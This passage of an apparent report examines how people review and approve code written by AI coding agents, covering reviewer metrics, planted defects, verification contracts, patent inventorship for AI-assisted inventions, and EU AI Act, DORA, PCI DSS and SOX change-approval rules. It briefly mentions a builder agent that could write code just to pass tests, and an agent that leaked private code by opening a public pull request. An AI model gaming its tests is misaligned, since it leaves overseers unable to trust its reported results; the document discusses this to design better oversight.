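The rejection rate depends on the quality of the code as well as the quality of the review. Let b be the share of changes with a serious fault, d the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of good changes that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The rejection rate is then

r = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones rejects 4.95% of all changes. A reviewer who rejects 5% of changes at random has almost the same rejection rate but lets through nearly all the faulty ones.

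GAIE uses this signal in a risky way. A type of task can move to a lower tier after at least 20 clean deployments in a row if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, among other conditions. A reviewer who approves everything stays under that limit, so inattentive review can help a type of task qualify for even less review. Kang suggests monitoring how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify changes, but he doesn't make either a condition for moving down.

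The figure also misses decisions that the platform can't represent. At Manji's start-up, an engineer might approve a change provided someone fixed a problem first, and the platform counted this as an ordinary approval.

### Comments and planted defects

A question about the app's retries is better evidence of review than a long delay, but companies can't simply count comments, because a model may have written a thoughtful comment posted under Brandt's name. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that between 39% and 46% of surveyed developers used AI to draft review comments that they then handled themselves, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously. In the public pull requests that Duma and colleagues studied, agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

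Comments that bring in facts from outside the code are more convincing. An engineer at Manji's start-up said the useful reviews "tested the claim against real domain data." Brandt could do the same by comparing the limiter's thresholds with traffic from the last sale. A model with access to the data can do this too, so the comment would be evidence of a good review but not necessarily of Brandt's own understanding.

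Planting defects directly tests whether reviewers catch faults. The shop could give Brandt an ordinary-looking pull request with a known fault, such as a limiter floor of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and see whether he notices. The shop would need a separate safeguard to keep the fault out of production if he approved the request.

A few planted defects give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If Brandt finds eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for his rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Jarmak (2026) illustrates the same problem for automated graders in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*: with two defects in a sample, missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. The shop could combine results for the whole team, but that wouldn't show which reviewers were struggling.

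The score also depends on which faults are planted, since Brandt may be good at spotting wrong numbers and bad at noticing a missing requirement. If he suspects a test, he may read more carefully than usual. A low score isn't always the reviewer's fault, and Jarmak notes that reviewers can seem ineffective because the interface hides the evidence they need. A planted defect can also test the gate. When Brandt rejects it, the shop should confirm that the change actually stops, because some systems record a rejection and let the work continue.

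### Asking people to explain the change

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding by asking. Their comprehension audits are meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but the procedure would work for the limiter:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and study it.
2. They meet the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI.
3. They grade the answers. The group needs a thorough understanding of the design, what the implementation does and the process behind it, though no single person has to know everything.
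4. If the group fails, development of that work and any release that depends on it stop until the group has fixed the problem. Repeated failures have wider consequences.

An auditor could ask Brandt why the limit falls as the queue grows, and what the mobile app does when the service refuses a request. His answers would reveal far more about his understanding than a timestamp does. But they would show what he understood on the day of the audit, and he might have approved the limiter without reading it, then studied it the night before. Holding the audit soon after the approval, without much notice, would reduce this problem.

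Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. This supports their concern about review, but they give no results from a trial of these audits, so it doesn't show that audits would improve review.

They also write that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless." That is too strong if comprehension means knowing the code. Someone who doesn't know how a limiter works can still confirm that customers could order during a realistic test, and refuse the release if they couldn't.

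### Reviewing specifications and evidence instead of code

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that people should review what a program must do and the evidence that it does so. A specification grows with the number of requirements and risks, whereas agents can produce any amount of code. Their design has a person approve a Verification Contract before the agent starts. The contract lists guarantees and the evidence each one needs. For the limiter, a short version might be:

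```
requirement:    keep orders working during a sale
guarantee 1:    accept 400 requests/s with an empty queue
guarantee 2:    never accept fewer than 40 requests/s
guarantee 3:    recover when refused clients retry at once
evidence:       load tests for each guarantee
open question:  may the limiter refuse a customer who is paying?
```

A separate agent, the verifier, writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface without seeing the code. It then reads the code and adds more tests. The agent that wrote the program, the builder, receives examples of failures but never the tests, so it can't write code just to pass them. A person then reads a report of what the verifier confirmed, what failed and what it couldn't check, and decides whether to release the program.

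This would have caught the agent's last edit to the limiter, because a floor of 0.01 breaks the second guarantee. Brandt wouldn't have needed to find the changed number among the other lines.

Sion and April tested part of the idea on three small services with 46 planted faults, running the experiment five times on each. The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults. A verifier that used the same model but hadn't seen the builder's conversation detected 95.4%. It did better on 11 faults and worse on one, with no difference on the other 34. A verifier from another company also detected 85.1%, but a single pair of models can't show whether using different providers helps in general.

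The verifier also found gaps in the specifications. When it worked from the specification before seeing the code, it raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. This is valuable because a person can answer a question, such as one about customers in the middle of paying, without reading any code.

The results for release decisions were worse. A gate that accepted the verifier's tests at face value would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Six of these errors disappeared when Sion and April corrected a fault in the program that ran the tests, but eight remained. The builder never produced a faulty program, so Sion and April couldn't measure how many faulty ones the gate would have stopped.

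The experiment also left out human review. The verifiers worked directly from specifications, and nobody approved a contract or used a report to decide whether to release. The experiment therefore gives some support for separating the agent that tests from the agent that builds, but none yet for the claim that people make better decisions when they review contracts and reports instead of code.

### A healthcare platform without code review

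*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes the operator of a healthcare practice's software, who couldn't review the code her agents wrote because she had no formal training in software engineering. Instead, she approved or revised each proposed approach, tried the result on a private test version, and decided what went into production. A separate agent reviewed the code. The agents had no access to production data.

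There is some evidence that this worked. Incidents and reviews had led to a large collection of automated checks, which Ferris and Bonilla compared with security guidance that hadn't been used to build it. The checks covered 69 of the guidance's 84 items, or 82%. Coverage means only that a relevant check existed, so this result doesn't show that the platform was secure.

The operator could judge what she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The failures were in things she couldn't see:

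- Monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks pass and ten never run, such a report gives 100%.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

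She became suspicious of tests that only passed, so she had targeted faults recreated to see whether the tests would fail. The shop could do the same with its load test by removing the limiter and confirming that the test fails. It should also state how many checks it expects, so that a missing one counts as a problem. Khan and Kumar K S found that agents left similar gaps in the sessions they studied.

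Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform through two interviews and six months of records. They don't claim that her method reduced defects or would be enough for anyone else.

Specifications can be wrong as well. In the projects with records of these reviews, Abdo and Brom's reviewing agent reported at least one problem serious enough to block progress in the first version of each of the four specifications. Common complaints were unproven technical claims and goals that nobody could test objectively. No one independently confirmed that all of these were real defects, but approving a vague specification does little to settle what will be built.

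Brandt should review the limiter's contract first, because it is shorter than the code and makes him decide what should happen during a sale. But the third guarantee exists only because someone thought of the retries. If Lind forgot them when writing the ticket and Brandt forgot them when approving the contract, the verifier might flag the omission, or it might test everything else and report success. Someone who knows the mobile app should therefore also read the contract, and the shop should keep reviewing the code itself for changes where a missed requirement could do serious harm.

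## What the records show about who conceived an invention

If the shop wanted to patent the limiter, a patent court would ask who thought of the invention. Even a careful review of the limiter's contract and code would do very little to answer that, because people can understand and approve an idea that came from somebody else.

Under US law, an inventor must be human. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, a physicist and computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor, according to R&D World. The Patent Office refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, agreed that only people can be inventors. Other courts have similarly held that copyright requires a human author. Mondaq's *AI As A Tool, Not A Legal Actor* points out that the Federal Circuit did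 not decide what happens when a person invents something with AI's help.

A person becomes an inventor through conception. *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994) defines this as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research. Building the invention or showing that it works is called reduction to practice, and generally doesn't make anyone an inventor. Lind's wish that the orders service would survive a sale is only a goal, so it doesn't count as conception.

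An inventor can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. The Federal Circuit's *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2025) concerned rival claims to a gene-editing system. The university's scientists had described it in a notebook and e-mails from March 2012, then spent months on experiments that mostly failed. The Patent Office's appeal board took their doubts as a sign that they hadn't yet conceived it. The court sent the case back because the board should have asked whether the doubts led the scientists to change the idea itself, and whether routine methods were enough to make it work. By the same reasoning, the failed load tests in the orders agent's session might undo an earlier conception if somebody had to find a new rule for the limit, but not if the agent only had to fix a coding mistake.

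### The 2024 test and its replacement

In February 2024 the Patent Office published guidance for inventions made with AI. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, and applied it to one person working with an AI system. The guidance, as quoted in Mondaq's *The Human Element*, required that person to make "a significant contribution to the invention".

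The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (28 November 2025) withdrew this approach entirely. The Office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. If one person worked with an AI system, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

The new guidance can be stricter if read literally. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, which lawyers call limitations. If Lind thought of three important limitations and the agent supplied the fourth, her contribution might have been significant enough under the 2024 test. The 2025 test is whether she had "all the limitations of the claimed invention" in mind. Yet Rich and Borella, on the blog Patent Docs, see the change as a friendlier attitude towards applicants under a new administration, based on the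 same case law.

Lawyers also describe the current test in different ways. *The Human Element* still describes it as whether a person made a significant contribution to the conception. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) says that a significant contribution relative to the AI is no longer the test. This is closer to the guidance, but the guidance is a set of instructions for examiners, and a court could read the precedents differently.

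The *Pannu* factors still apply when several people are involved. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

If a colleague in operations had told Lind over lunch to tie the limit to the queue, that colleague would probably be a joint inventor. If Brandt had only mentioned that rate limiters usually have a minimum, he probably wouldn't be one.

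Suggesting a solution to one problem can be enough to make a person a coinventor, but an agent that made the same suggestion couldn't be one. In the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), the cables in a prototype railing panel rotated when workers tightened them. Two employees of a quality-control company suggested changes, which became part of the final design, and nobody in the case disputed that both were coinventors.

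### Why the inventor's word isn't enough

Lind can't prove conception just by testifying that she had the idea. The Federal Circuit's *Apator Miitors ApS v. Kamstrup A/S* (2018) shows how strictly courts apply this rule. Apator needed to prove that its inventor, Jens Drachmann, had conceived an ultrasonic meter before a competing application whose filing date was 18 days earlier than Apator's own. It offered his e-mails and drawings:

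- One e-mail said "a sample is attached", but nothing in it identified the file.
- Two others mentioned a presentation without showing what it contained.
- The drawings carried a modification date almost two years too late. Drachmann said his file names showed that they were older, but only his testimony explained the naming system.

Only Drachmann's testimony made each document relevant, so none could support that testimony. The court held that an inventor's unwitnessed documents can't corroborate the inventor's testimony on their own, but can help alongside better evidence.

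The corroboration can take many forms. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* quotes a ruling that there is "no particular formula" for it. In another case, described by Morrison Foerster, it was enough that colleagues had seen a working prototype, even though they didn't know every detail.

*Apator* and the gene-editing case arose under older rules that allowed the first person to invent something to win the patent. Applications filed since March 2013 generally follow a first-to-file system, so an early conception date is no longer enough to win a patent. Conception still determines who the inventors are, and courts still require corroboration. In the Federal Circuit's *BearBox LLC v. Lancium LLC* (2025), Austin Storms of BearBox claimed that Lancium had patented his invention after a dinner conversation at a Bitcoin mining conference and an e-mail with four attachments.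 According to IP Update's *No Co-Inventorship Absent Corroborated Conception*, the courts compared his evidence with the patent one limitation at a time, and the attachments didn't show the patented subject matter.

Exact times can matter too. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standards for AIA Derivation Proceedings* describes a dispute over who had taken an idea from whom. The Patent Office's board found that both men had conceived the invention on the same day in February 2014, but the Federal Circuit later held that the board had used the wrong legal framework.

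A good session log would avoid some of Drachmann's problems. A digest can identify the exact file that Lind gave the agent, and a value lodged with an outsider shows that the log entry existed by a certain time. But the words in the prompt are still Lind's own. A court might accept an independent system's record of them as corroboration, or might treat it like an unwitnessed notebook with reliable dates. Involving another person as well would be safer. If Lind sends Brandt her description of the limiter before the agent starts, and he replies with a question about it, he can testify to what she knew.

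### A claim with four limitations

Suppose the shop's lawyer drafts this claim:

```
A method of protecting an order service, comprising:
  (a) counting the orders waiting in a queue;
  (b) calculating a request limit that falls in a
      straight line as the count rises;
  (c) keeping the limit at or above a fixed minimum; and
  (d) refusing requests that exceed the limit.
```

The claim might fail for other reasons, such as an older system that did the same thing. To decide who conceived the invention, the lawyer has to find out where each limitation in the claim came from. Three hypothetical histories lead to the same code but to different answers.

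In the specification-first case, Lind writes a page on 13 October that contains the formula and describes all four limitations. She commits it to the repository and sends it to Brandt, who asks why the minimum is 40. The next morning Lind gives the page to the agent, which writes the code.

Lind types a one-line prompt that gives the agent only a goal, to keep the orders service from failing. At 09:41 the agent proposes a plan with all four limitations, and she approves it three minutes later.

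*Rewritten rule.* Lind starts with the same prompt, but the agent proposes a limit of 400 requests per second while fewer than 1,000 orders are waiting, and 40 otherwise. She realises the limit could jump back and forth whenever the queue is near 1,000. She tells the agent to lower the limit linearly instead and keep the minimum of 40. The agent revises its plan, and she approves it.

| Record | Specification first | Goal only | Rewritten rule |
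|---|---|---|---|
| Dated prompt | Lind gave the agent a complete idea | Lind stated a goal and none of the limitations | The first prompt states only the goal, but her reply states (b) |
| Specification | Someone using her account had described all four limitations before the run | None exists | None exists from before the run |
| Plan approval | Lind accepted a plan that followed her page | Lind accepted all four limitations after the agent had written them | Lind accepted a plan that combined her (b) with the agent's (a), (c) and (d) |
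| Merge review | Brandt approved the finished code | Brandt approved the finished code | Brandt approved the finished code |

Lind has a strong case in the specification-first history. Her page gives the formula, so an ordinary programmer could have written the limiter from it, and the agent only reduced her idea to practice. The page must contain the actual rule, because an instruction like "adapt the limit sensibly" would have left (b) to the agent. A lawyer would also need to know where the page came from, since Lind might have asked a chatbot to write it the evening before. The commit shows which account added the text and, with a reliable timestamp, when it existed, but not who thought of it.

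The goal-only history is much weaker evidence that Lind conceived the invention. Crowell & Moring warn that a business shouldn't assume a person is the inventor just because they gave an AI tool a broad objective and adopted its solution. Lind could still be the inventor, since she may have thought of the queue rule the week before and typed a short prompt because she was in a hurry. But she would need evidence beyond her own testimony, and a court might wonder why she left the most important part of her idea out of the prompt.

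In the rewritten-rule history, whether Lind conceived the invention depends on how the claim is worded. The straight line is the limitation she changed, and the log contains her reply. By then she also knew the other three limitations, because she had read them in the agent's plan. If the use of a tool's ideas is allowed, she has a decent argument that she conceived the whole claim. But if the lawyer broadens (b) to "a limit that falls as the count rises", her improvement no longer distinguishes the claim from the agent's proposal, because the agent's sudden switch already met that description before she replied.

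Crowell & Moring and Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) both recommend rechecking the human contributions whenever the patent claims change. A general note such as "AI helped with the design" wouldn't be enough for this check. Novak Druce Carroll's checklist includes records of each person's technical work, the relevant AI inputs and outputs, and dated drawings, code changes and tests.

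### Specifications and approvals as evidence

Brandt's approval is identical in all three histories. It identifies a finished commit and comes after every limitation exists, so it can't show who supplied any of them. If approving finished code counted as conceiving it, Brandt would be the inventor in all three.

Better proof of understanding wouldn't solve this problem. Brandt might explain the limiter perfectly in a comprehension audit of the kind Bodkin and colleagues propose and still have invented none of it. Lind could have invented it without reading any of the code, which might worry a regulator but doesn't weaken the case that she conceived it.

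A review comment can be evidence of inventorship if it adds something to the claim. If Brandt had written during the review that the minimum should rise when the app reports failed payments, and the shop later claimed that feature, his comment would be dated evidence of his own contribution, and he might qualify as a joint inventor on the patent.

Approval of a plan comes earlier than approval of code, but often still too late to show that the approver conceived the invention. In the goal-only history, Lind's approval shows that the plan was open in her session three minutes after the agent wrote it. The approval may show that she supervised the agent, but Crowell & Moring stress that the record should establish conception and not just supervision.

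A human-written specification is much better evidence of conception because it contains the idea and predates the agent's output. The 2025 guidance says that conception depends on an inventor's ability to describe the invention with particularity, and that without such a description an inventor cannot objectively prove that they had the complete idea. Rich and Borella advise inventors to make sketches or write descriptions before using an AI tool, keep their prompts and the replies, and record any changes they make to the AI's designs.

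However, some specifications do not describe the invention. The limiter's Verification Contract, in the format that Sion and April propose, covers the minimum in (c). But many rules would satisfy it, so it is not evidence that anyone had thought of the straight line in (b). A company that uses such contracts for review would need a separate design note for its patents.

### Conceiving by recognition

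Suppose that, in the goal-only history, the agent had offered three plans and Lind had immediately seen why a limit tied to the queue was better than the other two. From then on, she could have explained it to any programmer. It is unsettled whether recognising the value of the agent's idea would count as conceiving the invention.

None of the Federal Circuit decisions from 2025 and 2026 discussed here involved an invention made with AI. Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) says that the hardest cases may fall between using AI to refine an idea a person already has and relying on it entirely for a solution. In *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) consider the lack of case law serious enough to propose an organised experiment with selected cases to produce some.

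The first argument for Lind is that she met the definition of conception once she understood the plan, because she then had a definite and complete idea in her mind. The 2025 guidance says that AI systems can generate ideas and still be tools. It quotes *Shatterproof Glass v. Libbey-Owens Ford* (1985), which lets inventors "use the services, ideas, and aid of others". It also cites *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997), which repeats a point the Supreme Court made in 1853 about Samuel Morse and the telegraph, that an inventor can get information from books or experts and still be the inventor.

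But conception means *forming* an idea, and Lind read this one on a screen. If her colleague in operations had explained the same rule to her, the colleague, not Lind, would have conceived it. It is hard to see why getting the explanation from a program should make her an inventor. The Morse passage is about information and advice that an inventor uses to reach a solution, but the agent gave Lind the solution itself.

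The guidance's section on plants also counts against her. Citing *In re Beineke* (2012), the Office says that the inventor of a new plant must have contributed to its creation, as well as having appreciated that it was unique and reproduced it. The Office applies the same rule to plants developed with AI. Plant patents have their own statute, so the comparison isn't decisive, but under *Beineke* appreciation alone isn't enough in that part of patent law.

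Lind's lawyer could reply that the colleague has a better claim to the patent, while nobody else has a claim to the agent's idea. That means Lind wouldn't be taking anything from another inventor, but it doesn't show that she invented something. Under the definition in *Burroughs Wellcome*, the argument that recognizing an idea isn't enough seems stronger. Lind has a stronger case if she did more than choose a plan, for instance if she combined two of them or worked out that one needed a minimum. To prove that, the shop would need to keep the rejected plans and her replies, as well as the version she accepted.

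### What happens in litigation

The Patent Office presumes that the people named in an application are the inventors, so its examiners will rarely ask for a session log. Rich and Borella think the Office is unlikely to consider inventorship before it grants a patent or when it reviews one afterwards. Applicants also have no general duty to say that they used AI, according to Novak Druce Carroll. But they must disclose information material to patentability, which could include serious doubt about whether Lind conceived the limiter. Such doubts are worth raising with a patent lawyer before filing.

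Disputes over who invented something usually come later, when the patent is worth fighting over. Fortress Iron's owner had the idea for its railing panels in March 2013, and the company sued Digger Specialties for infringement in January 2021. Digger learned only during the lawsuit about the two men who had fixed the cables. Fortress added one of them to the patents but couldn't find the other, Hua-Ping Huang, who had left his job in 2016. A court can correct the list of inventors only if everyone concerned has notice and a chance to be heard, so in April 2026 the Federal Circuit held both patents invalid. Fortress filed a petition the following month (Fortress Iron, 2026), so anyone relying on the decision would need to check the petition's outcome.

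Mondaq's *Who Invented That?* applies the ruling to AI. If a court found that an AI system had conceived the whole claim, there would be no omitted person to add as an inventor and apparently no way to save the patent. The article advises companies accused of infringement to look into how the patent owner used AI. In the goal-only history, the best evidence against the shop would be its own log, which would show a prompt with no limitations followed by a plan with all four. The log's tamper-evident timestamps would make it hard to argue that the record was wrong.

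This could tempt a company to keep no logs. Someone who challenges a granted patent generally needs clear and convincing evidence, so missing records may protect a patent that should never have been granted. But inventors have to sign a declaration, and Lind could have to answer questions about the session under oath. If she knew the idea wasn't hers and deliberately claimed it anyway, a court could refuse to enforce the patent. Deleting records once a lawsuit is foreseeable can also lead to penalties, and the AI provider or the hosting platform may still have copies. Without the log, the shop would also lose evidence that helps Lind in the other two histories.

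Reading the log before filing makes more sense. In the rewritten-rule history, the lawyer could keep the straight line in the claim. In the goal-only history, the shop could skip the patent and either keep the limiter secret or publish it so that nobody else can patent the idea.

The shop should also keep the sessions behind each planned patent much longer than its other transcripts. A US patent normally lasts for 20 years from filing, and Fortress's lawsuit began almost eight years after the original idea.

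### Legal privilege and accidental publication

Sending the session log to a lawyer wouldn't make it secret. Attorney–client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts or engineering records that already existed. Lind wrote her prompts to get a limiter built, so the shop would probably have to hand them over if they were relevant to a lawsuit.

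A memo from Lind to the patent lawyer about who thought of each limitation would normally be privileged. But if the shop used the memo in court to prove her conception, it could lose the privilege for the memo and related communications. It is better to have the proof in an ordinary engineering document, such as the page of 13 October. Lind should also avoid pasting the lawyer's advice into an agent session, because that could weaken the claim that the advice was confidential, especially if the provider or many colleagues can read the transcript.

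Inventions can also become public by accident. US law generally gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after they disclose their own invention, but the European Patent Office has no comparable general grace period, so a single disclosure before applying could rule out a European patent. An agent could disclose an invention this way by opening a pull request in a public repository, which is how private code became public in the 2025 incident that Ganesan describes.

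Publishing code and prompts to make them verifiable, as Santos's prototype does, carries the same risk. Sending a prompt to an AI provider isn't publication, but the provider's terms matter. Crowell & Moring advise companies to check how a tool stores data, uses it for training and protects confidentiality before anyone enters unpublished technical information.

### Inventorship in Europe and Japan

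The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Patent Office all require a human inventor, as Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* explains. They differ in how they describe an inventor, and some authorities check very little.

| Place | Who counts as the inventor | What this could mean for Lind |
|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office | A person who contributed to the technical solution | The office checks that she is a person, but not whether she is the right one |
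| United Kingdom | The "actual deviser" | The goal-only history would still leave doubt about what she devised |
| Germany | A person, even if the entry also mentions the AI's role | The form could name her as the person who prompted the agent |
| Switzerland | A person with enough involvement in the AI's work | Recognising the result could help her, together with other contributions |
| Japan | Contributors to the inventive ideas in the description and drawings | Ideas that she contributed could count even if the final claims leave them out |

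Shchetynin and colleagues explain that, under its guidelines, the European Patent Office doesn't verify that an application names the right inventor. It checks only that the named inventor is a human being, a requirement it applied in Thaler's case. A dispute about whether the named person was the inventor has to be resolved in other proceedings. A European application that names Lind is therefore little evidence that she conceived the limiter.

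Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted an entry naming Thaler as the person "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention", R&D World reports. Thaler objected to the wording, saying DABUS doesn't work with prompts. The entry met the requirement to name a person, but it would do very little to help a US court decide who conceived the invention, because prompting alone isn't conception.

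Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court comes closest to accepting that recognising an invention is enough to make someone its inventor. In June 2025 it indicated that an inventor could be someone who had supplied training data, shaped the AI's processing and recognised the output as patentable. In the goal-only history, Lind did only the last of these, so she might not qualify as an inventor even under the Swiss approach.

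These differences matter if the shop files abroad first and then wants to use that filing date in the United States. The 2025 guidance requires the two applications to have at least one human inventor in common. If the foreign application names both Lind and the agent, the shop can list Lind alone in the US version and still use the earlier date. If it names only the agent, the Patent Office won't accept the earlier date.

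## What regulators and auditors require, and which records answer them

An auditor could accept a limiter designed entirely by the agent, as long as the right people controlled its release. Who those people are depends on which rules apply to the orders service. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply to the shop.

### When the EU AI Act applies to coding agents

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk under Article 6 if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.

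Writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so when the shop runs `orders-coder`, it is a "deployer" of an AI system, but not of a high-risk one. The limiter isn't an AI system, even though a language model wrote its code, because it applies a fixed formula. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the European Commission (2026) notes in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification that not every software application meets it.

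The duties under the Act can depend on what the code becomes part of. Suppose a bank's agent writes part of an AI model that scores loan applicants. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the company that develops the model has a provider's duties for the whole system, including the part the agent wrote. The agent remains a development tool. Kainan and Hershman also conclude that the Act's rules on logs and oversight apply to a high-risk system in operation, but not automatically to a tool that produced another product.

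Kang maps the strictest tier of GAIE, his system for sorting changes by risk, to the Act's article on human oversight. This is a poor match, because approving the scoring code in March doesn't give anyone the means to override the model in September.

An agent can also become part of the system it builds. If it wrote and ran a new scoring rule for each applicant, it would take part in the credit decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

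A company could also end up with a high-risk system by accident, because Annex III includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the shop used a model to grade Brandt's reviewing from session logs and review comments, that model could be high-risk even though the coding agent isn't. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary for companies, adds that deployers must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

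The shop must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty in July, so companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A training certificate for Brandt would help show that the shop had met this duty, but it wouldn't show that he understood the limiter.

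### Logs, oversight and quality management

For a high-risk system such as the loan model, five articles of the AI Act matter most:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 14:** the provider must design it so that people can oversee it during use, which includes being able to ignore its output, intervene or stop it.
- **Article 17:** the provider must have a quality management system.
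- **Article 19:** the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26:** the deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and also keep the logs for at least six months.

Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires logs of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and follow its operation. These logs must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. That is also the only use for which Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result, and the law allows exceptions to this requirement.

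A company therefore needs other records to show that competent people were in charge. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't enough. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they are allowed to decide, what should make them intervene, whom they contact when they do, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Article 17 comes closest to covering the coding agent. It requires the quality management system to include procedures for design, development, quality control and testing, and a description of who is responsible for what. If agents write the loan model's code, those procedures would have to explain how people specify, review and test that work. The review attestations and load tests described earlier would be good evidence that the bank followed the procedures. But Article 17 doesn't prescribe a pull request, a second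 reviewer or a session log. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies apply Article 17 in proportion to their size.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components.

Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Change records are therefore important for providers that use coding agents, because an agent could redesign the loan model through forty small pull requests, none of which looks significant alone. If the bank wants to rely on the exemption, someone has to compare the current design with the design of 2 December 2027.

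### Independent approval under DORA

Other rules apply to software changes whether a person or an agent writes them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. It would cover a licensed payment company that the online shop set up to run its checkout, but not the shop itself, which isn't a financial company.

Article 9 of DORA requires companies to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their systems in a controlled manner. Article 17 of the accompanying technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, says companies must have mechanisms to ensure that the functions that approve changes are independent of those that request and implement them.

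Lind therefore can't supply the independent approval. She requested the change by writing the ticket, so it doesn't matter whether she or the agent counts as the author.

Whether Brandt counts as independent is less certain. He didn't request or write the limiter, but he belongs to the orders team, and the rule refers to functions rather than individuals. A supervisor could accept him or insist on someone outside the team. To be safe, the payment company could have Brandt review the code and a release manager from another department approve the deployment. An AI reviewer's approval would be a risky substitute, because the provision doesn't mention AI and the company would have to argue that a program can be an independent function.

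The standards allow emergency changes but require the company to document, reassess and approve them afterwards. Koch's "waived" record would meet the documentation requirement, since it gives the reason, the person and the expiry time. The company would still need a second record showing that someone later reassessed and approved the change.

### Code review under PCI DSS

PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard, which card companies impose through contracts. It applies to systems that handle card data or could affect its security. If the orders service receives card numbers, the limiter is also in scope because it runs in the same program.

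PCI DSS 4.0.1 requires a company to review its own software for vulnerabilities before release. If the review is manual, the reviewers must know about code review and secure coding and must not be the "originating code author", and management must review and approve the changes before release (requirement 6.2.3.1).

The shop should count Lind as an author of the agent's work, because letting her review it would amount to self-approval, which the requirement is meant to prevent. GitHub and GitLab do much the same when they stop the person who started their agents from approving the agent's work. The requirement's wording predates the widespread use of coding agents, so Lind could still argue, consistently with the text, that the agent was the author and she was free to review its work.

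However, the two conditions apply only to manual reviews, and the standard also allows automated ones. A company could therefore review its code with a suitable tool without having a second person read it. Under requirement 6.5.1, an authorised party must still approve every change to production, and the company must document that approval along with the change's reason, security impact and test results.

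Brandt's approval also doesn't meet the second condition unless he has management authority or a manager has delegated it to him. The hosting platform's record shows only that he was on the list of approvers, not whether he had that authority.

### US audits of financial controls

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors test the controls of the larger ones. If the shop were listed, its auditors would probably look at the orders service because it records sales. The limiter is unlikely to cause a wrong figure in the accounts because it only refuses requests, but the auditors would test how the company changes the whole program, since another change that avoids review could alter how the program counts revenue.

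The law has no rule about who may approve code. Management designs the control, and the auditor checks whether it addresses the risk and whether people followed it. If the shop's control is meant to stop anyone from changing a financial system alone, an auditor should reject Lind's approval of her own agent's work. If the written control bars only "the author" from approving a change, the shop should rewrite it before the audit to make clear whether that includes someone whose agent wrote the code.

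The US auditing standard AS 2201 also requires auditors to determine whether the person performing a control "possesses the necessary authority and competence" to perform it effectively. A list of approvers can show authority. To assess competence, auditors look at a person's role and experience and ask how they do the work. An auditor would typically ask Brandt what makes him reject a change. His answer would show how he reviews in general, but not whether he understood this limiter.

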